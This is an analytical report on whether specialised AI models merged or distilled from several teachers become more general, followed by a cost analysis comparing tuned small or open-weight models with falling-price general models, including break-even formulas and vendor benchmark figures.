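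Several companies have merged models they once offered separately. In September 2024 DeepSeek combined its chat and coding models into DeepSeek-V2.5. Its reasoning model, R1, remained separate until DeepSeek-V3.1, which could answer with or without long reasoning. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA note in their Nemotron-Cascade report that V3.1 performed about as well as the latest R1 on reasoning tests. But the two had different base models, so this does not show that merging caused no loss in performance.

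Alibaba first released Qwen3 as a set of models that could work in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes. It then returned to separate versions for each mode, and the dedicated reasoning models did significantly better than the combined ones had.

The Nemotron-Cascade team tested whether a small model lacks the capacity both to reason at length and to answer directly. They trained one 8-billion-parameter version only to reason at length, and another on the same reasoning examples plus direct answers. The second version matched the first on reasoning. The team credits this to giving both kinds of answer to the same general prompts, and to splitting prompts equally between the two modes when training on human preferences. Alibaba's difficulty may therefore have come from its training methods rather than from a conflict between the two modes.

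### A step in scaling or a sum of specialities

One interpretation of these systems is that specialisation has become a step in scaling. The specialists start from a broadly trained base model and are combined into a single general one, and training them separately is a convenient way to use more reinforcement learning. The other is that the final model's generality is only the sum of the specialities its developer chose. Under both, the merged model should do well at tasks its teachers practised, but the interpretations differ on how well it should do at other tasks.

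Some results suggest that separate skills reinforce each other. Ultra beat its teacher on command-line tasks, with a particularly large lead in data science, and NVIDIA suspects that practice in office work helped. When NVIDIA trained its reasoning teacher further in subjects such as sociology and the humanities, the teacher's scores in science and mathematics also rose. But Ultra or its teachers had already trained in all these areas, so the results show this effect only within the training domains.

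The choice of teachers fits the other interpretation better. NVIDIA trained its office teacher for the kinds of tasks in GDPval, a test of professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. Ultra's score on GDPval then rose from 28.9 to 46.7 percent. That gain would raise an average over benchmarks and look like greater generality, although NVIDIA had only added another speciality.

Developers report conflicting evidence on whether training on one kind of tool use improves others. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning on coding and web search alone did not raise scores on three other tests of tool use. Training on 4,417 artificial tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, in 1,827 simulated settings raised scores on all three, even though the tests used tools absent from training. The variety of the tasks may explain the improvement, or the tasks may just have resembled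 the tests more closely. Xiaomi, by contrast, found that training on about 120,000 coding environments also improved other tool use, mathematics and general reasoning.

The ByteDance experiments by Wang and colleagues are closer to the needed test because they compare merged models with the original outside the training domains. In one experiment, they distilled a coding teacher and a long-document teacher into one student. The student improved on all three tests of the separate skills. But on questions about long programs, which require both skills, it scored 44 percent, the same as before training, while the teachers scored 50 and 58. Combining coding with tool use went somewhat better, raising the success rate on real software faults from 6.6 to 8.1 percent, though the teacher scored 9.8.

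Their results on harder mathematics need more caution. The team classed a test as outside the training domain if at least one specialist scored 97 percent or less of the original model's score, so the definition itself required some decline among the specialists. Another experiment avoids this problem by using a larger general model, Qwen3-32B, as the teacher. The student reached 99 percent of the teacher's average score on the easier tests but fell 3 points below its starting level on the harder ones.

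The losses were avoidable. When a more varied set of problems made up 10 percent of the training data, the student taught by Qwen3-32B beat the original model on all five tests. In another run, the team added coding problems on which a frozen copy of the original model acted as the teacher. This raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 60.8 to 67.5 percent, slightly above the original model's, and lowered its school mathematics score by only 0.2 points. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 also uses a frozen copy of the student among its teachers to limit this kind of drift.

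These experiments used small models and narrower data than a commercial developer would use. They give reason to doubt that a merged model has become more general just because it matches its specialists on their own tests. They do not show that large models with ten or more teachers have the same weakness, although a preliminary run with a 235-billion-parameter model gave no sign that the weakness becomes minor in larger models.

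A better test would hold one domain out. A developer would train specialists in two, five and then ten other domains, keeping the total amount of training fixed, merge each set into one model, and test it on the held-out domain. The tests should include newly written problems and tasks that combine several skills. As the number of other domains grows, scores on the held-out domain should rise above the base model's if specialisation is a step in scaling, but stay flat or fall if generality is only a sum of specialities.

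Companies that already have ten or more teachers could run a version of this experiment that takes less compute by leaving out one teacher at a time and repeating only the merging stage. NVIDIA would also have to leave the missing domain out of mixed reinforcement learning, because Ultra's student was trained on every domain in that stage before its teachers were involved.

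## What each route costs

Training ten specialists and merging them is a project for a large AI developer. An ordinary company with one known task only has to choose between paying once for a specialised model and continuing to buy answers from a general one. If both do the task well enough, the choice depends mostly on cost.

### The break-even volume

A specialised model has a one-off cost, F, which covers data, training and evaluation, including the labour of labelling and testing. After that, each query costs p_s, while the same query to a general model costs p_g. A query here means a whole request, however many tokens the model uses to answer it. After N queries, the company has spent F + p_s × N on the specialised route or p_g × N on the general one. The two are equal when

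N = F/(p_g − p_s)

Suppose an insurer pays $0.50 for a general model to process each claim. A small tuned model would cost $90,000 to build and $0.05 per claim to run, so the insurer would break even after 200,000 claims. At a million claims a year, that would take about ten weeks, after which the insurer would save $450,000 a year. At 20,000 claims a year, it would take ten years.

### A general price that keeps falling

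Ten years is far too long to assume a constant price, because developers keep releasing cheaper models of the same ability. Let the general price fall at a constant rate k, so that after t years it is p_g × e^(−kt), while p_s stays fixed. With r queries a year, the specialised model saves money at a rate of r × (p_g × e^(−kt) − p_s) dollars a year. The saving reaches zero when

t = ln(p_g/p_s)/k

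Up to that moment, the queries would have cost r × (p_g − p_s)/k on the general model and r × p_s × ln(p_g/p_s)/k on the specialised one. The difference is the most that the specialised model can ever save:

S = (r/k) × [p_g − p_s − p_s × ln(p_g/p_s)]

If F is larger than S, the company never gets its money back.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, which makes k = ln 13 ≈ 2.565. For the insurer with a million claims a year, the two prices become equal after 2.303/2.565 ≈ 0.90 years, or about 11 months. The greatest possible saving is

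S = (1,000,000/2.565) × [0.50 − 0.05 − 0.05 × 2.303] ≈ $131,000

The $90,000 model still pays for itself, but in 16 weeks instead of ten, and the total profit is about $41,000. If the specialised model takes three months to build, the general model's price will already have dropped to $0.26 when the specialised one is ready. The insurer could then save at most about $51,000, which is less than the $90,000 it spent, so it would lose money.

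The calculation makes the strong assumption that both models are equally good. The purpose-built ARC systems of 2025, for example, cost far less per puzzle than the leading general models but solved fewer puzzles. If the insurer's tuned model makes one more mistake per hundred claims than the general model, and each mistake costs $45 to correct, the extra mistakes cost $0.45 per claim and cancel the whole initial saving. A tuned model that makes fewer mistakes than the general model would save money on corrections, and could be worth building even if it were no cheaper to run.

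The insurer could also rebuild its model on a newer, cheaper base. Suppose it does so after a year, and the new version costs a thirteenth as much to run as the old one. The general price is then $0.038 and the specialised price $0.0038. The specialised model is still ten times cheaper, but the difference between the two prices is a thirteenth of what it was, so the second version can save at most about $10,000. Even if the insurer could rebuild continuously and for free, so that both prices always fell together, the total saving would never exceed r × (p_g − p_s)/k, or about $175,000. Rebuilding makes sense if it is very cheap, or if lower prices lead the insurer to use the model much more.

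### How fast general prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the work behind the 13-fold estimate. Epoch AI compared the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question with o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

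How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached a given score. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. They fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors catch up. Research cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a correct answer fell about 25-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and threefold on another.

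Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices with estimates of each model's ability and found that the price per token, at constant ability, fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The results differ partly because Zhu's main index covers all the models on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest, and because a price per token leaves out any saving from models that need fewer tokens. But following the cheapest listing doesn't close the gap, since the lowest price per token among models above the median ability of January 2025 fell 37 percent a year.

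The table applies these rates to the insurer with a million claims a year.

| Yearly fall in the general price | Basis | Until prices are equal | Greatest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Epoch AI, for a newly reached level | 6 months | $78,000 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, average | 11 months | $131,000 |
| 4.7-fold | Epoch AI, two years after a level is reached | 18 months | $216,000 |
| 40 percent | Zhu, price per token | 4.5 years | $657,000 |

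Epoch AI's measure is closer to what the insurer needs, since the insurer can choose the cheapest model that does the job. But it relies on benchmarks, and developers may train on similar questions. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's ability scale showed signs consistent with contamination, and removing them more than halved the estimated decline under two of three statistical methods. A cheap new model might therefore match an expensive old one on public tests but not on insurance claims. The price of doing the insurer's task with a general model would then fall more slowly than the 13-fold rate, and a specialised model would save more.

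The fall in prices also benefits mainly customers who keep changing models. The list prices of models already on sale fell about 7 percent a year in Zhu's data, and nearly all the rest of the decline came when new models appeared. Half of the decline came in two months, and none came from January to July 2026. A company on the general route has to test its prompts on each new model before switching. This testing involves no training, but it is a recurring cost that the formula omits.

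OpenAI's releases in late 2026 show how unevenly costs can fall. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, at 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two had the same score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average over many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) describes a cheaper model, released less than four weeks later, that scored one point below Astra and cost $0.72 per task, against $3.26 for Astra and $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at about 15 percent of its cost per task. That fall took eleven weeks, partly because Astra's starting price was so high. At a steady rate of 13-fold a year, it would have taken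 about nine months.

A general model's price per task varies with its reasoning effort. On the October version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort, at a cost of $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, at $0.98 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A seller who compares a specialised model with a general one at maximum effort can make the saving look ten times larger than it is for a customer for whom low effort is enough.

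### The lag of open-weight models

Most specialised language models start from open-weight ones, since customers can rarely tune the newest closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the best open-weight score was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

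How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to make 60 percent of it use private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Open models may have fitted the public tests too closely, or the new tests may cover subjects they are weaker in. The gap was widest on expert questions and scientific research tasks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on a set of command-line tasks. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

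If open-weight models lag by a few months, that hardly matters for a task that models could already do a year ago, such as sorting routine claims, but it matters more for a task that only the newest models can do. By the time an open-weight model can do the newer task, closed developers' prices for that level of capability may have started to fall. If those prices fall 13-fold a year, they drop by about a third during a 64-day lag.

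Open-weight models are also general models that anyone can use without tuning, so they compete with the specialised models built from them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the price of the best open model in September at 60 percent of the closed leader's. The insurer's p_g should therefore be the price of the cheapest general model that does the task well enough, which may be the model it planned to tune.

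### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (NVIDIA, June 2025) argues that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents. It counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device, which at the time usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agent splits a job into many steps, most of them narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion.

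The paper also describes how a company could make the change:

1. It records the requests that its agent sends to a large model, along with the answers.
2. It collects 10,000 to 100,000 examples and removes private information.
3. It groups similar requests to find the tasks that recur.
4. It tunes a small model for each of those tasks, sometimes on the large model's answers.
5. It repeats the process as new requests come in.

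This lowers F because the agent produces its own training data. A company would need to check that its supplier's terms allow it to train on the answers.

How much a company saves depends on what share of its requests it can move to a small model. The researchers estimated that small models could reliably handle 40, 60 and 70 percent of the requests in three open-source agents. They based these estimates on reading how the agents work and did not test them. If the insurer moved 60 percent of its requests to the $0.05 model and left the rest at $0.50, its average cost would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = $0.23. That would save 54 percent, compared with 90 percent if it moved every request.

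Another arrangement is to send every request to the small model first and pass the ones it can't handle to the general model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends this as the default. If the small model passes on a share q of requests, the average cost is p_s + q × p_g. At the insurer's prices, this is cheaper than using the general model alone if q is below 90 percent. The difficulty is in detecting the requests the small model can't handle, because it won't pass on a request when it is confident in a wrong answer.

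The NVIDIA researchers take seriously the objection that a company running its own small model may leave the hardware idle for most of the day, while a large provider keeps its hardware busier by serving many customers. Suppose a server costs $3 an hour and can answer 10,000 queries an hour. At full load, each query costs $0.0003. A million queries a year is only 114 an hour, so each one costs 2.6 cents, nearly 90 times as much. Staff to keep the server running cost extra. Renting a shared server that swaps adapters between customers avoids much of this expense, but the researchers conclude that whether the small model is cheaper varies from case to case.

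Lang1 and the small model that sorted patients' requests both beat much larger models after learning from a hospital's own records, which supports the researchers' claim about ability. Evidence from other kinds of agent work would better test the 40 to 70 percent estimates. Ideally, someone would replace the large model in a running agent step by step and count the failures.

Miessler (2026), in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* ("SOTA" means state of the art), takes the opposite view. Miessler argues that people with wider experience are better even at seemingly narrow tasks, such as labelling emails or reviewing security alerts, and expects the same of models. Companies would then mostly use general models in several sizes, all getting cheaper, and supply the details of each task in the prompt. Miessler offers this as an intuition and reports no measurements.

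The NVIDIA researchers answer that an agent can divide its work into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little. That is plausible for extracting a date, but less so for deciding whether an email is a threat. Even a narrow task can include unfamiliar cases. A tuned model may perfectly handle most insurance claims, which resemble earlier ones, but a claim for a greenhouse hit by a drone requires knowledge that isn't in the training set. An average score over typical claims would hide this weakness, so the insurer would have to test rare claims separately and weight them by the cost of a mistake.

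### Noeri's figures

In November 2026 Noeri published unusually detailed evidence for the specialised route. The company sells a service in which an AI system improves an open-weight model for a customer's task by changing the model's training data, harness and weights. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) compares the resulting systems with two general models on eight benchmarks. The table shows each system's best score, as a percentage, and its cost per task.

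| Test | Noeri | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0 ($0.13) | 55.4 ($0.52) | 40.2 ($0.06) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4 ($0.02) | 35.8 ($0.39) | 22.0 ($0.04) |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5 ($0.92) | 18.5 ($6.40) | 7.7 ($1.29) |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 67.8 ($0.49) | 56.0 ($0.35) | 48.9 ($0.15) |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1 ($0.024) | 59.2 ($0.068) | 61.0 ($0.012) |
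| DrugDiscoveryBench (drug discovery) | 75.7 ($0.30) | 74.8 ($0.58) | 75.8 ($0.42) |
| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0 ($0.08) | 70.3 ($0.54) | 81.4 ($0.13) |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9 ($0.02) | 79.9 ($0.15) | 73.5 ($0.07) |

Noeri's systems lead on the first five tests. On the last three, the best general model is level or barely ahead, but costs more. Noeri sells these systems and reported the figures itself, and its comparison leaves out the strongest general models of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside evaluator could settle much of the doubt by running all of these models on new, similar tasks, with equal effort spent on the general models' harnesses.

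Noeri also tested one of its base models without specialisation, which helps separate the effect of tuning from that of the base. On PRBench, the base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 48.7 percent at $0.018 per task, and Noeri's cheapest specialised version of it scored 57.4 percent at $0.021. So the low price came almost entirely from the open-weight base, and specialisation added about nine points, enough to pass Opus 5.5. The higher score of 66.0 percent cost six times as much per task.

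The same DeepSeek model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' October index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5. If Noeri's figures are right, a model far behind in general ability can be ahead on a known task after specialisation. The figures don't show that it improved on other tasks.

The break-even volume varies widely between these tests. Suppose a system costs $100,000 to build. On Harvey LAB, Noeri's cheapest version costs $0.35 per task and Opus 5.5 costs $6.40, so a law firm would break even after about 16,500 tasks. On HealthBench Professional, the cheapest version costs $0.006 and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $0.012, so a clinic would need almost 17 million tasks. The clinic would have to justify the project by better answers rather than savings. The law firm would still need a lawyer to check every task, because even the best version completed only 40.5 percent of them.

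### Speed, privacy and control

Some companies choose a small or open-weight model for reasons other than price. A small model answers faster, and a company that runs it on its own machines doesn't have to send private data to anyone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A company that holds the weights can also keep using the model if its supplier retires it.

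An untuned open-weight model has all these advantages too. Tuning matters when the model that fits on the device isn't good enough without it, which happens less often as general models improve. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### Who pays for general training

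Developers of general models have far larger one-off costs, but they spread them over far more users. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and answers 100 billion queries before it is replaced, its training costs one cent per query. If the insurer's $90,000 model answers a million queries in its useful life, its one-off cost is nine cents per query.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This covers both training and answering queries. Customers pay some of it through prices, and investors pay the rest. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that part of the fall in prices may come from companies selling at a loss. If so, prices for general models could fall more slowly or even rise once investors want profits, and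 the insurer's specialised model would save more than the formula predicts.

A company that tunes an open-weight model does not pay to pretrain it, because the developer that released the weights already paid for that. F therefore covers only the last and cheapest part of making the specialised model. Lang1 is an exception because its developers pretrained it themselves.

This arrangement depends on someone continuing to release strong weights. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a widespread fear that cheap open models will destroy the profit margins of the leading closed developers, whose revenue pays for much of the largest-scale training. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat is smaller than it looks, because closed developers are also cutting the cost of each level of ability. If open releases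 stopped, companies could keep tuning the weights they already had, but those would fall further behind with every new general model.
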